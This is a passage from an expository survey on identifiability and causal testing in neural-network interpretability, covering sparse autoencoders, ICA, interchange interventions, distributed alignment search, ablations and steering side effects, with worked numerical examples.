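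A method can also fail when CSI is true. Kun Zhang (2022), in *Computational causal discovery*, gives an example with two measured variables, lifestyle (X) and mortality risk (Y), and two hidden ones, physical activity (U) and food consumption (W). U and W are unconnected, independent and not Gaussian. With one choice of numbers, the true equations are:

- X = U + 0.5W
- Y = 0.5X − 0.5U + 0.75W

Here, an intervention that raises X by 1 raises Y by 0.5. But if we substitute the first equation into the second, the U terms cancel and Y equals W, so X = 0.5Y + U, with U independent of Y. LiNGAM would therefore wrongly conclude that Y causes X, and more data would make that conclusion look more certain.

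The method fails because physical activity affects mortality risk in two ways that cancel, and because neither measured variable has noise of its own. Kun Zhang shows that researchers can recover the right direction in a linear non-Gaussian system like this one, even with hidden confounders, if they assume that neither of these things happens. They can usually test whether a relationship is linear and whether the noise is Gaussian, but they generally can't test whether the effects of hidden variables cancel.

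Experiments also require assumptions, but usually safer ones. A researcher who assigns a treatment by tossing a coin knows what made the treatment vary, whereas one with only observations has to infer this from the data, and there may have been no suitable variation. Jiji Zhang therefore recommends treating observational results with more caution and checking them by experiment where feasible.

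## What can be recovered from activations alone

The methods described so far start with variables already chosen, such as altitude and temperature. In a neural network, researchers have to find the variables first. Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model, computes 2,304 activations at each layer for every token (a word or part of a word), and a concept such as politeness usually affects many of them.

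Suppose a much smaller layer has two activations and represents two concepts, sentiment (S) and formality (F). The concepts are independent and Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the layer mixes them:

- A₁ = 0.8S + 0.6F
- A₂ = −0.6S + 0.8F

Both activations also have variance 1, and their covariance is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. Since they are jointly Gaussian, they are independent. The points form a round cloud that looks the same however we rotate it, so a researcher who sees only the activations and looks for two independent Gaussian concepts could report S and F, A₁ and A₂, or any other pair of perpendicular directions.

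The choice still matters. If the researcher took A₁ to be sentiment and raised it by 1 while holding A₂ fixed, sentiment would rise by only 0.8, and formality would rise by 0.6.

Statisticians have known this problem for decades as factor rotation. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) explains it partly by counting. Mixing 100 concepts into 100 activations takes 10,000 weights, but Gaussian data provide only 5,050 distinct variances and covariances to determine them.

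A model is identifiable if different parameters always produce different distributions of data. In one example of a model that is not identifiable, a computer draws a number from a Gaussian distribution and reports heads if the number is zero or more. The chance of heads depends only on the mean divided by the standard deviation. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives heads 69% of the time, and so does a mean of 10 with a standard deviation of 20, so no number of tosses can distinguish the two pairs of parameters.

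Independent component analysis can recover the concepts from activations, up to order and scale, if the activations are linear mixtures of the concepts, at most one concept is Gaussian, and there are no more concepts than activations.

### Why independence is not enough

Concepts are harder to recover when the mixing is nonlinear. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) describes a 1999 result by Hyvärinen and Pajunen that for any two variables, some function of both is independent of the first. One such function is A₂'s percentile among cases with the same A₁, as constructed in the first section. A₁ therefore qualifies as an independent concept, but A₂ does too, by the same argument.

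Non-Gaussian concepts no longer help, because a nonlinear function can turn each of them into a Gaussian variable, and we can then rotate these variables together as before.

Locatello and colleagues published a related impossibility result in 2019. Joshi and colleagues cite this and the 1999 result as proof that nobody can recover hidden variables from unlabelled data without assuming additional structure. Recovery is still possible with such structure. For example, Hyvärinen notes in *Publications* that the 1999 paper also gave an identifiable version of the problem that strongly restricts the nonlinear function.

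### Causal representation learning

Researchers in causal representation learning look for assumptions that make hidden causal variables identifiable. In the usual set-up, an unknown function produces the observations from concepts that a person could imagine intervening on. Researchers try to invert that function and recover each concept up to order and scale. The concepts may affect each other, so researchers usually cannot assume that they are independent. Instead, they look for extra information from interventions, different environments, time order or sparse changes.

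A second environment can solve the rotation problem. Suppose the variance of sentiment rises to 4, while formality and the mixing stay the same. The covariance of A₁ and A₂ becomes −1.44, so they are no longer independent. Only S and F are independent in both environments, so they can be identified up to order, sign and scale.

This works only if the concepts stay independent. Suppose both variances remain 1 but S and F become correlated, perhaps because the new texts include many cheerful formal invitations. Then S + F and S − F are the only directions that are independent in both environments, so the same procedure would report these mixtures as the concepts.

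Time order can help in a similar way. Suppose formality has a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring tokens, sentiment has one of 0.1, and neither predicts the other. Then A₁ has a covariance of about 0.38 with A₂ at the previous token, while S has none with F at the previous token. This difference would disappear if both concepts were equally correlated between neighbouring tokens. Hyvärinen and colleagues review proofs that time order, or an observed variable that changes the concepts' distributions, can make even nonlinear mixing identifiable.

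Researchers can also compare texts that differ in only a few concepts. If two reviews differ only in sentiment, their activations differ by a multiple of (0.8, −0.6). If they differ only in formality, their activations differ by a multiple of (0.6, 0.8). A plot of many such differences forms a cross, with one line along each concept's direction.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) normally use none of this extra information. They assume that only a few concepts are active at each token (sparsity), that each concept has its own direction, and that the activations are a weighted sum of these directions. There can be many more concepts than activation dimensions.

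Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the standard design:

1. **Encoder.** The encoder multiplies the activations x by a matrix, adds a constant to each result and sets negative results to zero. This gives a strength zⱼ for each feature.
2. **Dictionary.** The dictionary contains a direction dⱼ for each feature. The SAE multiplies each direction by its strength and adds them up to get a reconstruction, x̂ = Σ zⱼdⱼ + b, where b is a constant.
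3. **Loss.** Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to minimise the average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|. The first term measures the reconstruction error, and the second penalises the total strength of the features.

Their SAEs for Gemma-2-2B had 73,728 features, or 32 for each dimension of the activations. Between 80 and 320 of these features were active at a typical token. Some designs replace the sparsity penalty with a different limit on the number of active features. TopK keeps only the k strongest features at each token, BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature.

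Suppose an SAE's dictionary has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activations are (1.2, 1.6). The SAE can reconstruct the activations exactly by using the third feature with strength 2, or the first two with strengths 1.2 and 1.6. The total strength is 2 in the first case and 2.8 in the second, so the penalty is lower when the SAE uses the third feature alone.

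### Concepts that occur together

The same penalty can merge two concepts. Suppose two concepts have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and are always present together, each with strength 1. Two separate features would have a total strength of 2. A single feature in the direction (0.71, 0.71) reconstructs the same activations with a strength of 1.41, so training favours the merged feature.

No other method could separate these concepts from the activations alone, because the data contain only their sum, (1, 1), and any two directions that add up to it fit equally well. Joshi and colleagues point out that we cannot test whether sentiment varies independently of topic unless we see one change without the other.

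Partial overlap can also distort the features an SAE learns. Suppose the first concept is "animal" and the second is "dog", so that texts about dogs have the activations (1, 1) and texts about other animals have (1, 0). With one feature for each concept, the total strength is 2 for dogs and 1 for other animals. If the second feature points in the merged direction instead, the total for dogs falls to 1.41 and the total for other animals stays the same. Training therefore favours a dictionary whose "animal" feature is inactive for dogs. Researchers call this feature absorption. Someone using the "animal" feature to find texts about animals would miss the ones about dogs.

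### When a sparse description is unique

Sparsity can sometimes guarantee a unique answer. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, adapt a theorem about dictionaries in which no two different combinations of at most k features produce the same activations. If two such dictionaries both exactly reproduce a varied enough set of examples, using at most k features per example, they must be the same except for the order and scale of their features. The dictionary of three directions above meets the theorem's condition for k = 1 but not for k = 2, since (1.2, 1.6) has two descriptions.

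This theorem allows more concepts than activations and does not require the concepts to be independent. But for a dictionary of 16,384 features with only two active at a time, it uses a set of about 36 quadrillion examples, while Song, Muhamed and colleagues trained SAEs of that size on 500 million tokens. Real SAEs also do not reconstruct activations exactly.

Fewer examples than the theorem uses may be enough in practice. In a small simulation with 16 true features and three active at a time, the theorem's set would contain 940,800 examples, but TopK SAEs recovered the features almost perfectly from 50,000. Their average cosine similarity to the true features (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) was 0.97, compared with 0.63 for the standard design.

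### Guarantees that use changes in text or behaviour

Other researchers have proved identifiability by combining sparsity with additional information. Joshi and colleagues describe sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown number of concepts. If the differences are varied enough, the method recovers the concepts that changed, up to order and scale. It cannot separate sentiment from topic, for example, if the two always change together in the pairs.

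*Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, 2025) also uses the model's behaviour. In its main example, a language model reads a short biography and estimates whether the person earns a six-figure salary. The probability of "yes" is high for lawyers and low for painters. For people in medium-income jobs, such as accountants, it is higher for men than for women. This gives four classes of behaviour, which depend on two concepts, occupation and gender.

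The method compresses the activations into a few numbers and uses them to predict the class. The guarantee relies on two assumptions:

- The logarithm of each class's probability is a linear function of the concepts, apart from a term that is the same for every class.
- For each concept, there is a pair of classes such that changing this concept alone can move an input from one class to the other, while changing any other single concept cannot.

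The first assumption alone identifies the concepts only up to a linear mixture and a shift, which leaves the rotation problem unsolved. Adding the second assumption identifies them up to order and scale. In the example, gender distinguishes the two medium-income classes, and occupation distinguishes high-income jobs from low-income ones. To use the second assumption, the method requires that, for each pair of classes, some members differ in only one of the learned numbers.

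The second assumption would fail if the model predicted "yes" only for men in high-income jobs. Changing the gender would change the prediction to "yes" for a female lawyer, and changing the occupation would do the same for a male painter, so no single concept would distinguish the two classes.

Goyal and colleagues tested the method on activations from Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's open language model, using real biographies and simulated classes. They measured disentanglement, which is 1 if each learned feature captures at most one concept. Their method scored 0.86. In existing SAEs for this model, the two features that best predicted the class scored at most 0.49. Using the true concepts to choose the best SAE feature for each raised the highest score only to 0.76.

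This result supports the theorem, but the comparison gave the new method an advantage, because the researchers designed the classes to satisfy its assumptions and the SAEs had not been trained to predict those classes. Goyal and colleagues also applied the method to refusals and interpreted the two learned dimensions as harmfulness and topic, but they had no known concepts to check the dimensions against. They acknowledge that the sparsity assumption is hard to verify in a real model.

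### What next-token prediction guarantees

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, ask what a language model must represent in order to predict the next token well. They assume that hidden concepts with discrete values, such as topic or sentiment, produce the text. The concepts may affect each other in any way that doesn't form a loop. The theorem says that the activations f(x) at the model's last layer, for a text x, are approximately

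f(x) ≈ A log p(c given x) + b.

Here p(c given x) lists the probability of each possible combination of concepts given the text, A is a matrix, and b is a constant.

The proof assumes that the model has learned the true probabilities of the next token. It also requires that:

- the tokens' output weights are varied enough to span the whole space of activations,
- the text and its next token together almost determine the concepts, and
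- changing the next token does not change the probabilities of the concepts too much.

This helps explain why researchers often find that concepts correspond to directions in activations. If two texts differ only in gender, the difference between their activations depends only on how the probabilities for gender change. The difference between "king" and "queen" should therefore be similar to the difference between "man" and "woman".

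However, the theorem does not separate the concepts, because the unknown matrix A mixes them. Twenty concepts with two values each have 1,048,576 combinations, while a layer typically has a few thousand activations. Many different lists of probabilities could therefore produce the same activations.

Liu and colleagues used the theorem to test SAEs. For each of 27 concepts, they used a set of word pairs to train a linear classifier that estimates the concept's probability, then found the SAE feature that best matched this estimate. The average correlation was below 0.8 for all four types of SAE they tested, where 1 would mean perfect recovery. The best type was their own, which adds a penalty that encourages relationships among features. But the classifiers' estimates are also imperfect, so a correlation below 1 doesn't necessarily mean the SAE failed to recover the concept.

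### Guarantees from time and simplicity

*LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (Song, Sun et al., 2025) extends SAEs to use the order of tokens. It models activations as a linear mixture of concepts, where each concept depends linearly on concepts at earlier tokens, other concepts at the same token, and noise.

The theorem assumes that at most one noise term is Gaussian, that the system is stable over time, and that there are no more concepts than activations. SAEs are usually used because there are more concepts than activations, which violates the last assumption. Even if all three assumptions hold, the theorem identifies only the noise terms individually, and the concepts may still be mixed together.

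To identify individual concepts, Song, Sun and colleagues also assume that, within a single token, each concept either affects no other concept or affects at least one that no other concept affects. They report that the structures they found in real activations approximately satisfy the required conditions. This is weak evidence, because their training method favours sparse structures, which are more likely to satisfy the conditions.

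*Beyond the Black Box* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) relies on causal minimality, the principle of choosing the simplest causal model that explains the data. Its main theorem and experiments concern models that generate images from text. It treats a complex concept, such as a bicycle, as an effect of its parts, such as wheels and a frame. The method can identify a part only if some set of complex concepts shares that part and no others. Wheels would meet this condition if cars and bicycles shared nothing else. But if every object with wheels also had brakes, the method could not identify wheels separately.

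Kong and colleagues also assume faithfulness, and that the learned graph has no more connections than the true one. Nobody knows the true number of connections, so researchers have to choose how sparse the features should be. For a picture of a cat, too little sparsity gave a dense graph that was hard to interpret, and too much left out parts needed to explain the picture. Choosing the graph that is easiest to interpret is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the theorem's conditions hold.

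### Tests with known features

Researchers know the true features in a simulation, so they can check whether an SAE finds them. Korznikov and colleagues created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional activation space, with about 20 active in each example. They gave the SAEs the correct number of features and average number of active features. The table shows the share of true features each type of SAE recovered.

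| Type of SAE | All features equally common | Some features much more common |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

The three types of sparse autoencoder (SAE) in the second row explained about 67% of the variance in the activations when features were equally common, and 71% when they were not. But one of them, BatchTopK, recovered only 3 of the 3,200 equally common features. A good reconstruction therefore does not show that an SAE has found the true features.

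When some features occurred more often than others, the SAEs recovered mainly the most common ones. In that simulation, the most common 9% of features accounted for about 59% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% accounted for nearly 99%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct most of the activations while missing most of the features, including rare ones that might be very important to a safety researcher.

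The near-perfect result for TopK shows that the equally common features could be recovered from the data, so the other types failed because of their design or training.

These simulations leave out correlations between features. Korznikov and colleagues also tested the four types on a benchmark that includes them, and measured the average similarity between true and learned features. TopK again did best, scoring 0.64 with 20 active features and 0.83 with 100, while the others scored between 0.31 and 0.50.

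### Comparison with random features

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so researchers usually judge SAEs by indirect measures. Korznikov and colleagues tested these measures by training SAEs with some parts fixed, or nearly fixed, at random values. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The last column shows how accurately a single feature predicts a concept such as a text's language or topic. Guessing would give 50%.

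| Version | Variance explained | Concept prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 72.1% |
| Directions kept close to random ones | 78.5% | 65.9% |
| Directions fixed at random | 57.0% | 69.2% |
| Encoder weights fixed at random | 47.5% | 63.8% |

The paper also measured how easy the features were to describe. One language model wrote a description of each feature from texts that activated it, and a second used the description to predict which other texts would activate it. The predictions were about 90% accurate for the fully trained SAE and 88% for the version with nearly random directions. The two versions also did about equally well in a test of editing facts by changing features.

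With tens of thousands of features, some will match a given concept by chance, so high scores on these measures are not enough to show that an SAE has found the network's own features. Still, across three sets of activations from two models, the fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons and predicted concepts significantly better in 21.

In the version with nearly random directions, training could still change each direction, as long as it kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any of these directions could match a given true feature is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵, but a partial match is easy. If r is the starting direction and t is a true feature perpendicular to it, the SAE can learn 0.8r + 0.6t, which has a similarity of 0.6 with t. The encoder can also learn freely, so this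 version may contain a good deal of real information about the network.

A stricter version answers part of this objection. With a minimum similarity of 0.95, the largest possible similarity with t falls to about 0.31. The variance explained fell to 69.1%, but concept prediction fell only from 65.9% to 63.7%. So the objection weakens the comparison, but the usual measures remain in doubt. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs in general. They recommend comparing any new type of SAE with these partly random versions.

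TopK's advantage in the simulations did not carry over to this test on real activations, where its partly random versions also came close to the fully trained one.

### Agreement between training runs

If an SAE finds features that are really in the activations, two training runs with different random starting points should find mostly the same ones. Earlier work found overlaps as low as 30% for standard SAEs. Song, Muhamed and colleagues report much better agreement for TopK SAEs. They trained SAEs with 16,384 features on Pythia-160M, a small language model, and matched features one-to-one between runs to maximize the average similarity, which was about 0.80.

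This is a best-case figure, because for each type of SAE the researchers chose the settings that gave the highest agreement. Common features also agreed much more closely than rare ones:

| Times active per million tokens | Number of features | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

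Pairs with similar directions also tended to have similar meanings. About 83% of pairs had a directional similarity above 0.58. A language model compared automatically written descriptions of 20 of these pairs and gave them an average score of 8.3 out of 10 for similarity of meaning. Pairs with a directional similarity below 0.11 scored 1.7.

An agreement of 0.80 suggests that training moves TopK features well away from their random starting points. If two runs each learned 0.8 times a different random direction plus 0.6 times the same true feature, the similarity between their learned features would be only about 0.36. The higher agreement is evidence that the TopK features in Pythia reflect something in the activations, even though the measures Korznikov and colleagues tested can barely distinguish trained features from partly random ones.

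Imperfect agreement between runs does not always mean the features are wrong. In one simulation, Song, Muhamed and colleagues gave the SAE twice as many features as there were true ones. The average similarity to the true features was 0.95, but the agreement between runs was only 0.77. With spare features, different runs can learn different close matches for the same true feature.

Agreement between runs also does not show that the features are right. If sentiment and topic always change together in the training text, every run may find the same merged feature. The "animal" feature that is inactive for dogs could also appear in every run, because the loss favours it.

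## Testing by intervention whether a feature causes the output

Even if every training run finds the same feature, the network may not use it. To find out, researchers change the feature and check whether the output changes. Such interventions are difficult in most sciences. Hoover, for example, could not rerun the Korean War years without price controls. But anyone with a copy of a network can run it twice on the same text, setting any activation to any value in the second run and changing nothing else, so no confounder can explain a difference between the outputs. It can still be hard to tell what the changed activations represent and whether ordinary inputs ever produce such values.

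### Reading out a concept and changing it

Probes are simple classifiers that read concepts out of a layer's activations. A probe can be accurate even if later layers don't use the concept, but intervening on a feature can show whether they do. Researchers can ablate the feature by setting it to zero or to its average, patch it by replacing it with its value on another input, or steer the network by pushing its activations along the feature's direction.

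The results of these tests can differ from what a probe suggests. Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained small language models on artificial languages with known rules, then trained SAEs on the models' activations. In a language of arithmetic expressions, one SAE feature was active exactly when the sequence needed one more expression to be complete. If this feature controlled when the model stopped, turning it up should have made the model write just one more expression. But in all four of their examples, the model wrote the same number of expressions whether the researchers fixed the feature at its maximum, at zero or at minus its maximum. Changing a feature that was active only on adjectives also had no visible effect on how many adjectives the model wrote.

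The model must keep count somehow, since more than 99% of its sequences were valid. The SAE feature may be a by-product of the real counter, or only part of it. Menon and colleagues then added a term to the SAE's training. This term penalises the SAE when a blend of two tokens' features produces an output that differs from the same blend of the two tokens' outputs. The resulting features often did change the output in interpretable ways, though the researchers tested this only in their artificial languages.

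### Three levels of evidence about refusal

Joshi and colleagues classify evidence about networks using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between observational, interventional and counterfactual questions. The table applies this scheme to the earlier example of a language model that refuses requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around such refusals.

| Evidence | Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
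|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | Do the activations at this layer predict refusal? | Refusal can be read out here | Whether this layer helps to produce refusals |
| Interventional | Does replacing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing this layer changes refusals on the tested prompts | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether the result holds for new jailbreaks |
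| Counterfactual | After a successful jailbreak, what change to the activations would have made the model refuse? | This change would have caused a refusal in this case | Whether it would work on other prompts |

An average effect can hide what happens in individual cases. If a model refuses 60 of 100 harmful requests, and a change to its activations raises this to 80, the change may have turned 20 answers into refusals, or it may have turned 30 answers into refusals and 10 refusals into answers. Researchers can tell which happened by running every prompt with and without the change. Doctors can't make the same comparison when testing a drug, because no patient can both take it and not take it.

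Joshi and colleagues nevertheless think that counterfactual claims about an intervention nobody has observed are largely unverifiable without controlled data. One difficulty is that such claims are often about concepts. For example, to test whether a model would have refused a request if it had represented it as harmful, researchers need to know which change to the activations corresponds to representing the request as harmful.

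Joshi and colleagues also find that papers often claim more than their evidence supports. For example, a written description of an SAE feature may predict when the feature is active, but this is not evidence about the feature's effects.

### Interchange interventions

An ablation can show that a feature affects the output without showing what the feature represents. Causal abstraction is a stricter approach. Researchers compare the network with a simpler algorithm and check whether matching interventions on the two have the same result.

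Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it adds the first two, stores their sum, and then adds the third. Researchers think they know which activations store the first sum. They test this as follows:

1. Run the network on 1 + 2 + 3, the base input. The output is 6, and the stored sum should be 3.
2. Run it on 4 + 5 + 6, the source input, and record the same activations. The stored sum should now be 9.
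3. Run it on 1 + 2 + 3 again, but replace those activations with the recorded ones.

If the hypothesis is right, the network now adds 9 and 3 and outputs 12. If the activations have no effect, the output is still 6. If they hold everything the network needs for its answer, the output is 15. This test is called an interchange intervention, a form of patching in which the algorithm predicts the exact output.

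One pair of inputs is not enough to show which sum the activations hold. If they held the sum of the last two numbers instead, the intervention would replace 5 with 11, and the output would again be 12. A source input of 4 + 5 + 9 separates the two hypotheses, because the first predicts 9 + 3 = 12 and the second predicts 1 + 14 = 15.

Researchers therefore test many pairs. Interchange accuracy is the share of pairs for which the network's output after the intervention equals the algorithm's output after the matching intervention. A score of 100% across all possible pairs would mean the network behaves as the algorithm predicts under every intervention of this kind.

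### Distributed alignment search

In practice, a network rarely stores a variable in a few activations of its own. The layer with two activations in the previous section mixed sentiment and formality. Suppose the base text has a sentiment of −1 and a formality of 1, so its activations are (−0.2, 1.4). The source text has a sentiment of 1 and a formality of −1, so its activations are (0.2, −1.4). If we copy only the first activation from source to base, sentiment rises from −1 to −0.68, and formality rises from 1 to 1.24. If we instead replace the base's component along the sentiment direction, (0.8, −0.6), with the source's, the activations become (1.4, 0.2). Sentiment is then 1, and formality is unchanged.

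Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for such a direction, or for a subspace with several dimensions. If R is a matrix whose rows are perpendicular directions of length 1, the new activations are

h_new = h_base + RᵀR(h_source − h_base).

RᵀR keeps only the part of the difference that lies in the subspace, so everything outside it stays as it was in the base run. Researchers choose an algorithm, one of its variables, a layer and the size of the subspace. DAS then adjusts R by gradient descent, without changing the network's weights, to make the network's outputs after the swap match the algorithm's as often as possible. The researchers measure interchange accuracy on pairs not used for training.

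A middling score is hard to interpret. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, on a logic task in which the answer is "true" if conditions 1 and 2 are both met, or if condition 3 is met. Each condition is met half the time. The trained model was right on 99.7% of test inputs. At one point in the network, DAS found a subspace that seemed to hold the final answer, with an interchange accuracy of about 78%.

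Li and colleagues then sorted the inputs into two groups within which nearly all the swaps worked. Conditions 1 and 2 both held for most inputs in one group and for a minority in the other. We would expect this if the subspace encoded only condition 3. When base and source agree on whether conditions 1 and 2 both hold, swapping condition 3 always gives the predicted answer. When they disagree, the swap gives the predicted answer only if condition 3 holds in the source, which is half the time. If the conditions are independent, 62.5% of pairs agree, so the expected accuracy is 0.625 + 0.375 × 0.5, or about 81%.

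The researchers therefore added "conditions 1 and 2 both hold" to the algorithm as a separate variable, and using DAS, they found a nearly perfect alignment for it elsewhere in the network. A failed test used this way helps improve the hypothesis.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS assumes that each variable occupies a linear subspace, which the definition of causal abstraction does not require. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map between activations and variables can be any reversible function, almost any algorithm that solves a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves it. The proof assumes that different inputs produce different activations at every layer, that every output can be reached from each layer, and that the order of the algorithm's steps can be matched to the order of the layers.

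Suppose the network in the addition example really adds the last two numbers first. An unrestricted map can work like a lookup table, because each input has its own activations. When the test requires the first two numbers to sum to 9 and the third to be 3, the map can supply the activations that the network computes for 4 + 5 + 3. The output is then 12, as the false hypothesis predicts.

Sutter and colleagues found the same problem in experiments. In one, a language model reads text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. The researchers tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. A flexible nonlinear map reached perfect interchange accuracy even in untrained models with random weights. It also aligned the algorithm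 with the two smallest trained models, which cannot do the task.

In practice, the researchers could not align every algorithm. On another task, all the maps scored about 50% for one of three algorithms. They attribute this to the limited size of their nonlinear map.

Restricting the map to linear functions removes much of the problem. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose as the model learned the task, and came close to 100% only at the end of training. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) uses only linear maps for this reason. But the restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and researchers have found concepts that seem to be stored nonlinearly. A linear map can also perform part of the task itself, since Sutter and colleagues sometimes measured an interchange accuracy above the model's own accuracy on the task.

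Another safeguard is to test the map on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the nonlinear map failed. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited set of examples. A map that works on unfamiliar names is therefore better evidence than one that works only on new combinations of familiar ones. Running the same search on a network with random weights is also useful, because a high score there means the map is too flexible.

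### Several explanations that pass the same tests

A network can be compatible with many explanations even without a flexible map. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studies networks small enough to check almost every possibility. Its main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One algorithm for XOR checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then outputs 1 if only the first condition holds. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then outputs 1 if either condition holds.

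The network had two hidden layers with three activations each. The researchers searched for circuits, meaning parts of the network that give the right outputs when run alone. They found 85 with perfect accuracy, and each could be interpreted as a set of logic gates in an average of 536 ways. They also tested two algorithms directly and found 159 alignments with perfect interchange accuracy, some for each algorithm. With five activations per layer, the median network had about 910,000 circuit interpretations and 3,700 alignments.

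These tests were unusually easy to pass, because XOR has only four possible inputs apart from noise. When the researchers trained one network to compute several functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions, so more demanding tasks may rule out more explanations. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still contained 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

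Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would help, since using one or two more activations is a poor reason to reject an algorithm in favour of a different one. They suggest also requiring evidence that the parts left out of a circuit have no effect on the behaviour. This is sensible because a circuit can produce an output on its own without the full network relying on it.

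Another possible response is that an explanation doesn't need to be unique if it predicts and controls behaviour. Similarly, when several graphs fit the same data, researchers using the PC algorithm can still rely on the conclusions that all the graphs share. But for some purposes the choice of explanation matters. If several circuits can each produce a dangerous behaviour, disabling one may leave the behaviour intact.

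A swap can also change the output through a route the network does not normally use. Suppose one activation is 1 for positive texts and 0 for negative ones, but has no effect on later layers. A second is 0 for every ordinary text, but changing it would affect later layers. Copying the component along the diagonal between the two from a positive text into a negative one changes the negative text's activations from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). The output may change because the second activation changed, even though neither activation normally carries sentiment to the output.

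As Méloux and colleagues recount, Makelov and colleagues raised this problem of dormant pathways in 2023, and defenders of DAS replied that the subspaces it finds still allow people to predict and control the output. That is enough for steering a model, but not for explaining how it produces its ordinary outputs. In this example, swapping the two activations separately would reveal the problem, because the first has no effect and the second never differs between texts.

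### When an ablation changes nothing

An ablation may also fail to reveal a real cause, because a later component can compensate for the missing one. Suppose component A normally adds 2 to a word's score, and a later component B adds whatever is needed to bring the total to 2:

- B = 2 − A
- Score = A + B

When A is 2, B is 0 and the score is 2. If we ablate A, B becomes 2 and the score stays at 2. A researcher might conclude that A does not contribute to the output.

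This resembles a failure of faithfulness, because A's direct effect on the score and its effect through B cancel. But in a network, researchers can detect the cancellation by ablating A while holding B at its value from the original run. The score then falls from 2 to 0, which shows that A affects it directly. To find the cancellation, they have to suspect B or test many later components.

Many SAE features seem to have little effect when researchers remove them. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features that respond to a single word and its variants, so it is clear which output to check. They removed each feature from the activations and measured the change in the model's logit for that word, the score that determines the word's probability. In 178 of the 208 combinations of layer and SAE type they tested, removing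 these features lowered the logit significantly more than removing other features of similar strength.

Most individual effects were small. Among features for ordinary nouns, which made up about half the total, only 13% changed the logit by more than 0.1. A change of 0.1 alters the word's odds by about 10% if the other words' scores stay the same. The average effect was larger for numbers and digits, where 58% of features exceeded 0.1, and for function words such as "the", where 38% did. With thousands of features, even a small average effect can be highly statistically significant.

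In Gemma models, removing a feature from a late layer lowered the word's logit much more than removing one from an early layer, but removing an early feature disrupted the intermediate layers more. Measuring only the final logit can therefore understate an early feature's effect.

Cho and colleagues also read a prediction directly from the layer where they had removed the feature, and checked whether the word kept roughly the same rank among the model's candidate words. It did for 96–98% of features in LlamaScope, a collection of SAEs for Llama models, but for only 62–71% in GemmaScope, a similar collection for Gemma-2 models. They interpret a high percentage as a sign that other features in the layer are redundant with the removed one. This may be right, but a feature that contributed little in the first place would give the same result. The check also provides no evidence that later components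 compensate, because it uses only one layer.

A comparison of two types of SAE on the same models showed that a feature's measured importance depends partly on how researchers trained the SAE. An ablation result is therefore evidence about the particular direction one SAE learned, and may not hold for another SAE's feature for the same word.

### Steering one concept moves others

A feature that affects the output may affect more than the intended concept. For example, increasing a "positive sentiment" feature might also make a text more scientific, so the experiment would not isolate the effect of sentiment.

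In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated about 383,000 sentences, controlling four concepts (voice, tense, sentiment and subject area). They trained several types of SAE on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B for these sentences. The concepts looked well separated by the usual correlational measures, since most features tracked only one concept. But each concept was spread over many features, and predictions of a concept kept improving until the researchers used at least ten features.

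They then steered each model by setting one feature to five times its highest normal value, and used probes on the last layer to measure the change in every concept. Their selectivity score divides the change in the intended concept by the sum of the changes in the other concepts. The average score was between 0.25 and 0.33 in 11 of 12 combinations of model, SAE type and training data. A score of 0.25 means the unintended changes add up to four times the intended one. A few features were much more selective than average, so some concepts could be steered with fairly little effect on the others.

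The side effects were predictable, because steering two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. In principle, someone who had measured the side effects could choose a combination of features that cancelled them. But the researchers set the features far above their normal values, so these results may not hold for ordinary text. They also measured side effects with probes, so a change in a concept's score may be larger or smaller than the change a reader would notice.

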